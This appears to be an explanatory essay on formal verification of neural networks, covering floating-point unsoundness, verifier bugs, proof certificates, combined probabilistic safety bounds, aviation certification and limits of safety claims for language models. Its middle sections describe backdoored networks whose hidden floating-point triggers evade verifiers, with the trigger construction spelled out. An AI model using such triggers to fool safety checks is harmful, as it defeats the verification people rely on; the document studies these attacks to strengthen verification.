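The competition's object detector is a less obvious case. The network proposes many boxes that may contain an object. According to Ladner and colleagues, the property holds if at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. The property does not restrict the other boxes, so noise could make the network report an obstacle that isn't there without violating it.

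A network can also be stable but wrong, like the classifier from the first section that labels every image "car". Longuet and colleagues tested stability only on correctly classified series, but their complete classifier labelled 14.4% of the most urgent type D anomalies as medium urgency. The stability rates exclude these errors, so they must be combined with the accuracy figures to show how many urgent anomalies are reliably labelled correctly.

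A correct formula can change before it reaches the verifier. The old version of the standard query language had no precisely defined syntax, and Ladner and colleagues report that each program had its own parser, which accepted slightly different input. The language also had no trigonometric functions, so the designers of the power-grid properties added the calculation of constraint violations to the network itself. A mistake there would change the property even though the query file looked right. The new version has a formal grammar and supports nonlinear operations.

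### The network that runs

Sometimes engineers verify a simplified network because the verifier cannot handle the original. One competition set covers learned database indexes, which use neural networks to predict where a record is stored. The original system arranges several networks in a tree, and the output of one decides which runs next. Ladner and colleagues explain that verifiers did not conveniently support this switching, so the designers trained a single larger network to replace the tree. A proof about the replacement does not apply to the original system.

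Even with identical weights, the deployed network differs slightly from the mathematical function. Most machine-learning software uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant decimal digits. The computer rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. Above 16,777,216, this format can represent only even whole numbers, and adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Therefore

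(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

With 64-bit numbers, both calculations give 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add them in parallel, so the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the resulting differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs neural network verifiers produce.

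Two attacks from 2021 demonstrated the problem. Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in numerical precision between the verifier and the deployed network. Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors inside the verifier, in its solver for mixed-integer programs. They also showed how to add neurons to a network so that it behaves normally until a hidden trigger changes its behaviour.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) extend this idea in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where the verifier's bounds contain the exact output of the mathematical function, from practical soundness, where the bounds contain every output that the deployed program can produce. Verifiers that account for their own rounding can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

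Szász and colleagues designed triggers that detect the conditions in which a network runs. One trigger adds up 512 ones, then adds a large number, such as 16,777,216, and subtracts it again. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 512. If the large number comes first, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The researchers connected such sums to a digit classifier so that an unexpected result changes its answers.

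One of these networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when it processed 10 images at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed one at a time. Nothing else changed between the two runs, which used the same software on the same graphics processor.

They then gave the networks to eight verifiers in a total of 10 configurations. A practically sound verifier would not have proved stability for any of the 100 test images.

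| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that missed it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 10 |
| Order of additions, easy version | 0 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 6 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 10 |

The hardest version did not activate in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, although other orders of addition would activate it. All these networks also require an attacker who can modify the weights and knows something about the deployment. In an ordinary network, rounding matters mainly for inputs close to a limit, where a small change in the output can reverse the verdict. Szász and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shanmugavelu and others, who found adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations.

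A proof can still hold after rounding if its margin is large enough. If a verifier proves that the correct class always leads by at least 0.01, and engineers can show that rounding never changes a score by more than 0.001, then the correct class leads by at least 0.008 in the deployed network. The sabotaged networks have no such small limit on their rounding error.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier solves the problem only if the deployed network also uses it. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is practically sound if the deployed network always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Engineers can also use fixed-point arithmetic, where they can limit the rounding error.

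*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes a different approach, in which engineers write the network as an ordinary program, usually in C, and verify that program. They do this because ONNX, the usual file format for networks, leaves out too many implementation details. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap between a network and its implementation, for methods that bound how steeply the network's output can change.

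### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their UNSAT answers are wrong. In the main track of the 2026 competition, one new program, Agate, received 955 penalties. Its developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The other 12 programs received 180 penalties and credit for 24,126 answers, so the organisers penalised about 0.7% of their answers. The rate of false proofs may be lower, because the penalties also include missing or invalid counterexamples, or higher, because a false proof earns full credit if no other program finds a valid counterexample.

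An UNSAT answer can fall far short of a proof. The program SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs, searches for the extremes and reports UNSAT if none of the outputs it found violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still received credit for 204 UNSAT answers and only two penalties. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, received no penalties. This is encouraging, but it means only that nobody refuted its answers.

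A false proof is hardest to detect when a benchmark set contains few known counterexamples. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every property in the competition's vision-transformer set, and no program found a counterexample. The answers later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts this case and presents a way to create test problems whose answers are known in advance.

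Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs by a narrow margin but correctly classify the nearby inputs that an attack found. They then attacked the networks with 5,000 gradient steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and with a second set of attacks, and kept only the 206 counterexamples that stayed hidden. In one network, where each input could vary by 0.5, the hidden counterexamples were on average only 0.00026 from an input that the network classified correctly.

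They gave these properties to four verifiers and found false proofs from three of them:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when they split on neurons, each "proved" 10 of the 20 false properties for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their averages.
- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 19 of the 20 false properties for transformers, and 10 for a network with smooth activation functions.

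On most of the other types of network, no verifier produced a false claim. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed because they use a software library written on the assumption that the patches never overlap. The library's developers have since corrected the error. Agreement between two verifiers that share code is therefore weak evidence that their result is correct.

The competition adopted similar problems. Kaulen and colleagues note that every property in the 2025 set was false, so any UNSAT answer probably indicated a bug. The 2026 set also included true properties, and NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it.

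Another bug affected queries with several alternatives, such as the wrong classes that a verifier has to rule out. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports that one routine in an open-source verifier apparently returned only the result for the last alternative. If the network could mistake a car for a bicycle but not for a bus, and "bus" came last, the routine could wrongly report that the label "car" was stable.

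### Proof certificates and independent checkers

Some verifiers produce a proof certificate to make UNSAT answers checkable, as counterexamples already are. The certificate records the reasoning so that a separate and much simpler program can check it.

The small network with tolerance 0.6 gives a short example. Marabou would split on the second ReLU, and in the case where x is negative the output is y = x + 1. To rule out y < 0.4 in this case, the certificate combines three constraints:

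−x ≤ 0.5, y < 0.4, and y − x = 1.

Adding the first two gives y − x < 0.9, which contradicts the third. The certificate only has to list the number to multiply each constraint by before adding them. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The full proof needs four of these contradictions, because the ReLU has two cases and the property can be violated in two ways. The checker confirms each sum and that the cases cover every possibility. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the contradictions.

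*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) writes the multipliers as fractions so that a checker can use exact arithmetic. Users then do not need to trust the verifier. The certificate covers only the query as written, so it does not help if the region is too small or the deployed network rounds differently.

The main drawback of recording a proof is its size. Elboher and colleagues explain that the proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, and that verifiers must turn off some time-saving methods while recording it. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed facts that the verifier had learned but did not need. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

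Elboher and colleagues propose a way to produce proofs for larger networks. The method merges neurons with similar bounds into a smaller network whose outputs are intervals. One certificate proves that these intervals always contain the original network's outputs, and another proves the property for the smaller network. Elboher and colleagues had not yet implemented and tested the whole method.

The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. *PICID*, by Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), presents a verifier that combines Marabou with a solver for logical formulas and writes proofs in a standard format, so an independent program can check them. The verifier produced valid proofs in the vast majority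 of cases.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first certified checker for neural network verification, meaning one that has been proved correct. It explains that the checker is a better target for proof than the verifier, because a mature verifier is so large and varied that proving all of it correct would be close to infeasible.

Smaller parts of a verifier are easier to prove correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) studied the part of the verifier VERAPAK that divides an input region into smaller boxes. If the boxes leave a gap, the verifier may miss a counterexample there even if it checks every box correctly. The researchers used Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about programs, to show that the division is correct and always ends.

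Davis and colleagues' proof uses real numbers, but VERAPAK runs in Python with floating-point numbers, which can give different results because of rounding. For example, if a program keeps only three decimal places and divides the interval from 0 to 1 into three equal pieces, each piece is 0.333 wide. The third piece ends at 0.999, so no piece contains the inputs between 0.999 and 1. Davis and colleagues looked for differences of this kind by running the Python program on many generated inputs, which can find errors but cannot rule them out. They also assume that the external verifiers VERAPAK calls for each box are correct.

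The 2026 competition still accepted UNSAT answers without certificates. Ladner and colleagues name a requirement for proofs as a longer-term goal.

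## Inconclusive results and the overall safety claim

A large set of checks rarely ends with a proof or a counterexample for every property. Studies often group the unresolved properties as "unknown", but this label can mean that the bounds were too loose, that time ran out, or that a search found nothing.

When a result is inconclusive because the bounds are too loose, the verifier has run to completion, so running it again with the same settings will give the same result. For example, with a tolerance of 0.6, the lower interval bound for the small network from the earlier sections falls 0.4 short of the requirement. Engineers who record this shortfall can judge whether a slightly tighter method is likely to succeed.

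A verifier that times out was still dividing the region, so a longer run may settle the property. If the verifier splits on the inputs and has already proved the property in 31 of 32 equal boxes, only 1/32 of the region is still undecided. A study that lists the whole region as unknown loses this information.

When a search finds nothing, it gives no bound on the output, so engineers have no shortfall or partial proof to record. They can record only how hard they searched, for example the number of starting points and steps.

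### Why undecided properties belong in the denominator

Some studies exclude undecided properties when they calculate the failure rate, which can make the rate too high or too low. For the Boeing image classifier with pixel changes of up to 0.001, excluding the undecided images gives a failure rate of 25%, but the true rate could be from 10% to 70%. With changes of up to 0.01, the calculated rate is 100%, but the true rate could be as low as 50%.

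A figure that is too low is the more dangerous error. It is also a likely one, since undecided properties tend to be closest to failing. If a verifier's bounds are off by about 0.2 in every region, it proves the properties that hold by more than that, and a search refutes those with violations that are easy to find. The rest either hold by a smaller margin or have violations that the search missed.

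Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 properties. It proves 900, refutes 20 and leaves 80 undecided, of which 30 actually fail. The true failure rate is 5%, but dropping the undecided cases gives 20/920, or 2.2%. A shorter time limit could lower the 2.2% further by turning slow refutations into undecided cases.

This is only a tendency, because bounds are looser in some regions than in others, and a property with a wide margin can remain undecided. Software errors, like those in König's study, may not depend on the margin. An undecided property can also be true, as in the two Airbus networks, where the exact solver proved the property at every point that search and CROWN had left open.

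### Splitting the region and trying again

The simplest treatment is to count every undecided property as a failure. This takes no computation, and the resulting claim cannot overstate the network's safety. But the claim may be useless if many properties are undecided. With the verifiers for ordinary processors, König's photograph classifiers would have had a reported failure rate of 99%.

Engineers can instead divide the undecided regions and run the verifier again. At Collins Aerospace, Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents such a method for networks that approximate a function of a few bounded inputs:

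1. Divide the whole input space into regions.
2. For each region, state the property that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point.
3. Try to prove these properties by abstract interpretation.
4. Where a proof fails, collect or generate new data and divide the region more finely.
5. Try again on the new, smaller regions.

Heuristics guide the divisions so that the method needs as little new data as possible. Branch and bound also splits regions, but it needs no new data because a stability property compares the network's outputs only with each other. An error is the difference between the network's output and the correct output, which engineers may know only at the data points.

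New data can help resolve an inconclusive result. Suppose the correct output changes by at most 2 per unit of input, and a region of width 0.1 has one data point in the middle. The correct output is then within 0.1 of the data value throughout the region. If the verifier proves that the network's output is within 0.15 of the same value, the error is at most 0.25. This bound is too large to prove that the error is within a threshold of 0.2. In a region half as wide, with its own data point in the middle, the correct output is within 0.05 of the data value. If the verifier proves that the network's output is within 0.08 of that value, the error is at most 0.13 and the proof succeeds.

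The time needed to refine inconclusive regions depends mainly on the number of inputs. Suppose a function with three inputs has 1,000 regions and the proof fails in 50. Halving those 50 along every input gives 400 new regions, compared with 8,000 if engineers divided all 1,000. With ten inputs, the same 50 regions would give 51,200. If each new region needs a one-minute simulation, generating the data takes about seven hours for three inputs and five weeks for ten.

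If the network's error exceeds the threshold somewhere, further splitting cannot prove the property, because at least one region will fail at every resolution. New data may then reveal the fault, since a data point whose error exceeds the threshold is a counterexample.

### Sampling, restriction and monitoring

Engineers can also leave a region undecided and use sampling to bound the probability of a violation inside it. By the 3/N rule, 30,000 samples without a violation put this probability below 0.0001 at 95% confidence. One set of 30,000 samples is enough for all the undecided regions if engineers draw it from the operating distribution restricted to their union.

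The same method works for refuted regions, where the samples may contain violations. With three violations among N samples, the 95% upper limit is about 7.8/N, instead of 3/N with no violations. Reaching a limit of 0.001 then takes about 7,800 samples.

If the fallback is good enough, engineers can restrict the network to proved regions. A small program checks whether each input lies in a proved box and, if it doesn't, switches to a conventional algorithm or a human operator. This is practical when there are only a few input variables and their ranges divide into a manageable number of boxes. It rarely works with many variables and small boxes around test points, because each box covers so little of the input space. If every variable ranges from 0 to 1 and each box is 0.1 wide, one box covers 1% of a space with two variables, but only 10^−216 of a space with 216. Frequent switching between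 the network and its fallback can also disturb the system they control.

Levy and Perl suggest a run-time monitor, which checks the system during operation, to detect when conditions leave the certified domain, for example in extreme weather, and trigger a "minimum risk maneuver". For a car, that could mean pulling over, but an aircraft in flight has fewer safe ways to stop using a function.

Monitors can also be wrong. If violations have a probability of 0.0001 and the monitor catches 90% of them, the probability of an uncaught violation is 0.00001. But the 90% has to be measured on real violations, which are hard to collect when they are rare. False alarms can be a greater practical problem. If the network runs once a second and the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of normal inputs, it raises 36 false alarms an hour.

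### A combined bound

Engineers can combine the verdicts into a single claim about the probability of a violation in use. Under the operating distribution, let a be the probability that an input falls in a proved region, b in a refuted region, c in an undecided region and d outside everything engineers have checked. These four probabilities add up to 1. Where regions overlap, an input counts as proved if any proof covers it.

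Let q_b and q_c be the upper limits that sampling gives for the violation probability inside the refuted and undecided regions. In the proved regions the probability is zero. Outside the checked regions there is no evidence, so the calculation assumes that every input violates the property:

violation probability ≤ b·q_b + c·q_c + d.

| Part of the operating distribution | Weight | Limit on violation probability inside it | Contribution |
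|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuted | 2% | 0.001 | 0.0020% |
| Undecided | 7% | 0.0001 | 0.0007% |
| Outside everything checked | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.0027% |

In this example, the unchecked inputs account for 99.7% of the bound. A proof for every undecided region would lower the bound from 1.0027% to 1.002%, while halving the unchecked share would lower it to about 0.5%. The refuted regions contribute very little because counterexamples in them are rare and the system seldom operates there, but this would not hold against an adversary.

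The weights are shares of operation, not of test points. Even if a verifier proves 90% of the boxes around test points, the system may spend far less than 90% of its time inside those boxes. Engineers can estimate the weights from operating records. If 100 of 10,000 independent records are outside the checked regions, the estimate of d is 1%, but its 95% upper limit is nearly 1.2%. That difference is much larger than the combined contributions of the refuted and undecided regions.

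Proofs reduce the number of samples needed for a given bound. With sampling alone, 3,000 clean samples from the whole operating distribution give a bound of 0.1% by the 3/N rule, a tenth of the bound in the table. Engineers who can draw such samples can also sample the unchecked part, so they no longer have to assume that every input there is a violation. With proofs, they only have to sample the 10% of operation without one, and N clean samples from that part give an overall bound of 0.1 × 3/N. A bound of one in a million then takes 300,000 samples instead of 3 million. If proofs covered 99.9% of operation, 3,000 samples would be enough.

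*Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* (Mangal, Nori and Orso) proposes a similar division of labour, in which analysis of the network makes some of the sampling unnecessary. This works only where engineers can sample, and they cannot sample a sensor fault that nobody has thought of, so part of d may remain.

### Proofs that do not apply and confidence levels

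A proof may not apply because of a fault in the verifier, a badly chosen region or a difference between the verified and deployed networks. Let e be the probability that the proof does not apply. In that case, every input in the proved regions could violate the property, so the bound increases by a·e. With a = 90%, the bound rises from 1.0027% to 1.0927% if e = 0.1%, and to 1.9027% if e = 1%.

The value of e is a judgement about a single fact, whether the proof applies. The proof applies either on every flight or on none, so e does not mean that the proof fails on one flight in a hundred.

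Tests inside the proved regions can make this term much smaller. If 3,000 runs of the deployed program there produce no violation, the violation probability in those regions is below 0.001 even if the proof is worthless. The extra term becomes 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.0009%. Such tests guard against many verifier faults and against rounding in the deployed program, but not against a wrong requirement, because the tests and the proof use the same one.

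Confidence levels also have to be combined. If q_b and q_c each hold with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. For 95% overall, engineers can use 97.5% for each. A clean run then gives a limit of 3.7/N instead of 3/N, so reaching the same limit takes about 23% more samples. If engineers also estimate weights from records, those estimates need a share of the permitted 5% error.

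The result is a probability per input, but safety targets are usually probabilities per hour. A network that runs once a second receives 3,600 inputs an hour, so a bound of 1.0027% allows up to 36 violations an hour on average. A target of one violation in a billion hours would require a probability below 3 × 10^−13 per input. Many violations may be harmless, so engineers have to work out how often a violation leads to an accident.

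### The case for proof and the case for probability

Supporters of formal proof argue that statistical evidence cannot show that failures are as rare as aviation requires. Showing by testing alone, at 95% confidence, that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or over 340,000 years of flight by a single aircraft. Simulation is faster, but the simulator then has to be accurate for rare events too.

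A proof for a region of inputs also holds however often inputs fall in that region. If an airline changes its routes, inputs that were rare may become common, which can invalidate a bound estimated from samples but not the proof. Clavière contrasts the mathematical guarantee of a formal proof with statistical bounds, which come with a confidence level.

Mangal and colleagues argue that global correctness properties of neural networks should be probabilistic. Training is partly random, so a network is very unlikely to be correct on every possible input. If it violates a property only on extremely unlikely inputs, it may be reasonable to call it robust. Requiring a proof for all inputs is therefore too strict, and one counterexample is not enough to reject the network.

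One objection is that engineers have to estimate the input distribution from data, which contain the least information about rare inputs. Another is that rare inputs can be the most important ones. Suppose one in 10,000 inputs to a collision-avoidance network comes from a real emergency, and the network fails on every such input. Its violation probability is only 0.0001, but the network is useless. A separate limit on the violation probability in emergencies would solve this problem if engineers can describe emergencies well enough to sample them.

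Simulation and formal verification both require knowing which inputs the system will receive, since a proof over the wrong region is no better than samples from the wrong distribution. Formal verification is clearly better when an adversary chooses the inputs or when the acceptable failure rate is too low to test by sampling. Simulation is better when the network is too large for a verifier and a moderate failure rate is acceptable.

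### "Possibly perfect" software

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby connected proof and probability for conventional software in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They call software perfect if it will never fail in operation. Assessors cannot be certain that software is perfect, but they can assign a probability to it. A formal proof can raise that probability, and doubts about the proof or the specification lower it.

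A probability of perfection is useful when a program will run over a long period. If a program has an independent 0.0001 probability of failing on each use, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 uses is 63%. If instead the program has a 0.0001 probability of being imperfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 0.0001, however often it runs.

Littlewood and Rushby apply this to safety systems with two channels, such as a complex program and a simple backup that can each shut down a reactor. The system fails only if both channels fail. Engineers cannot simply multiply two failure probabilities, since both channels may fail in the same difficult situations. They can, however, multiply the probability p_A that the complex channel fails by the probability p_B that the simple one is imperfect:

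probability of system failure ≤ p_A × p_B.

This works because whether the backup is perfect does not depend on the situation, so it is no more likely to be imperfect when the complex channel fails. If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, the probability that the system fails is at most 1 in 100,000. The term for an unreliable proof in the previous calculation has the same form, with e as the probability of imperfection.

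The main objection is that nobody can measure the probability of perfection directly. Any given program is either perfect or not, so the number depends on expert judgement and experience with similar programs. The assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be connected, for example if both channels rely on the same mistaken description of the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate probability for doubts that affect both channels.

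Searches readily find violations in most neural networks, so these networks are poor candidates for a claim of perfection. Such a claim is better suited to a network with a simple backup that has been proved correct. It may also suit a small network if a verifier has proved the whole requirement over the entire input domain.

### A proposal for statistical certification

In 2026, Levy and Perl proposed that regulators accept statistical evidence that high-risk AI systems are safe. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require these systems to be safe without quantifying acceptable risk. Under their proposal, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer then uses RoMA and gRoMA, the statistical methods from the section on sampling, to show that the system meets the target.

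Levy and Perl compare the authority's decision to a speed limit, which reflects a level of risk that society accepts. Testers need only the system's outputs, so an independent body could repeat the test, including after every update, without seeing the weights. Formal proof requires the weights, and Levy and Perl consider it intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. That limit is out of date as a general rule, because verifiers in the 2026 competition settled properties of much larger networks, though often for very small input regions.

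To illustrate the proposal, they describe an emergency braking system that must detect pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. They multiply the failure probability under each condition by how often the condition occurs and add up the results. This resembles the combined bound above, but their sum has no term for conditions outside the list, which they leave to a run-time monitor. The sum also doesn't cover combinations, such as glare on a scratched lens, unless the authority lists them separately.

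Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate for the braking system, and the example raises further problems:

- Their target is one failure in a billion operating hours, but RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If one misclassified image counted as a failure, the target would be about 10^−14 per image.
- The test uses only images that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance. A network that misses 5% of pedestrians in clear images could still pass.
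- If the data fail the test for a normal distribution, the developer may narrow the domain until they pass. The certificate then covers the conditions that suit the method, which may exclude the most dangerous ones.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the authority may choose the wrong disturbances, and that the statistical bound can be so conservative that developers have to abandon a system that is safe enough. But their proposal to set an acceptable failure rate publicly doesn't depend on RoMA. An authority could set the target and let developers meet it with proofs, direct sampling or both.

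### What aviation rules ask for

Aviation authorities have left open the choice between proof and statistics. The EASA concept paper from the first section requires applicants to give measurable limits on how well a network generalises, and to show that it keeps its performance when moved from the training computer to the aircraft. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that EASA expects a mix of extensive tests and theoretical analysis. EASA is exploring formal methods and run-time monitors, among other techniques, as acceptable evidence.

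According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. An applicant therefore has no official rule for how many undecided properties are acceptable.

EASA limits the risk mainly by restricting where companies can use machine learning. Aviation software has an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D for minor effects and E for none. At first, EASA will not accept machine learning in items at levels A or B, and will accept only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service.

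After the concept paper, EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal limits the criticality of AI systems at first and requires organisations to monitor them in service. The proposal also rules out learning during operation in safety-related systems. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), will connect these general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

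In June 2026, EASA also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the paper to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026).

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how it supports the safety assessment. These questions apply equally to the checked and unchecked parts of the combined bound. The paper also proposes that an AI-based tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If applied to verifiers, this principle would favour those that produce proof certificates.

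EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project looked for practical ways to meet the concept paper's objectives. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) covers data quality, generalisation, and robustness and stability. The robustness task was to evaluate methods for checking that performance stays stable when data is corrupted or noisy, and to recommend how developers should use them. The consortium tested methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of aircraft damage in photographs, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system.

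A small input box covers little of what the project defines as robustness. The consortium notes that EASA's guidelines include edge cases, outliers, inputs from outside the expected distribution and adversarial inputs. It also found that no single method or tool could establish whether a dataset was complete and representative, so experts still have to interpret the results. This makes the weight d hard to estimate. Some common measures of generalisation were negatively correlated with actual generalisation, so they could rank the worse of two networks higher.

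The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is working from individual applications. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, because the pilot can reject the advice. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for several characteristics of a trained network, including its expected error and its sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes). A stability property is one way to write a sensitivity requirement.

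Both authorities are helping to develop the joint standard ED-324/ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first version will cover only levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on the development process rather than on testing the finished network. Levy and Perl make the same criticism of AI standards in general.

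EUROCAE opened the draft standard for comments in August 2025. The target month for publication was June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that month, still lists the standard as under development. Kirov also described it as unfinished in a 2026 conference talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, and predicted that formal methods would play a large role in safety assurance.

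### What can be claimed for large language models

No current verifier can prove a useful safety property of a large language model over a realistic range of texts. The proved regions therefore have zero weight in the combined bound, and any safety claim has to rest on sampling and on the share of queries that the samples represent.

Suppose a developer draws 30,000 queries at random from last month's records, runs the model on them and finds no harmful answer. At 95% confidence, the probability of a harmful answer to such queries is below 0.01%. If a new feature then adds a different kind of query that makes up 5% of the total, the bound becomes 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05, or about 5%. To lower it, the developer has to sample the new queries too.

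The test for harmful answers adds another uncertainty. Developers often use a second model as a judge because there is no formula for harm. If the judge detects 80% of harmful answers, an upper limit of 0.01% on the rate of flagged answers becomes 0.0125% for all harmful answers. The 80% is an estimate, and the detection rate may be lower for unfamiliar kinds of harm.

Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and others in which minor changes to a prompt's wording made leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. When a model's confidences fail RoMA's normality test, as often happens with typing errors, Levy and Perl accept that they cannot issue a formal certificate and suggest testing replacements with similar meanings instead. Those tests would support a different claim, since a model that handles synonyms well may still respond badly to typing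 errors.

A developer can claim, with a stated confidence, that one version of a model with fixed settings gives harmful answers at less than a stated rate on queries like those in the sample. The claim does not cover queries from attackers, who choose them to cause failures. If testers attack the model and find no failures, the developer can report how long they tried and which methods they used, but not a failure probability for other attacks.

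Engineers can still prove properties of the conventional software around the model. Suppose a language model can make payments only through a small program that rejects any amount above 100 euros. A proof that the program always enforces this limit holds whatever text the model produces. This design is close to Littlewood and Rushby's combination of a complex channel with a simple, possibly perfect one. Even with the proof, the model could make many small payments unless the program also limits their total, and it could persuade a user to send money another way.
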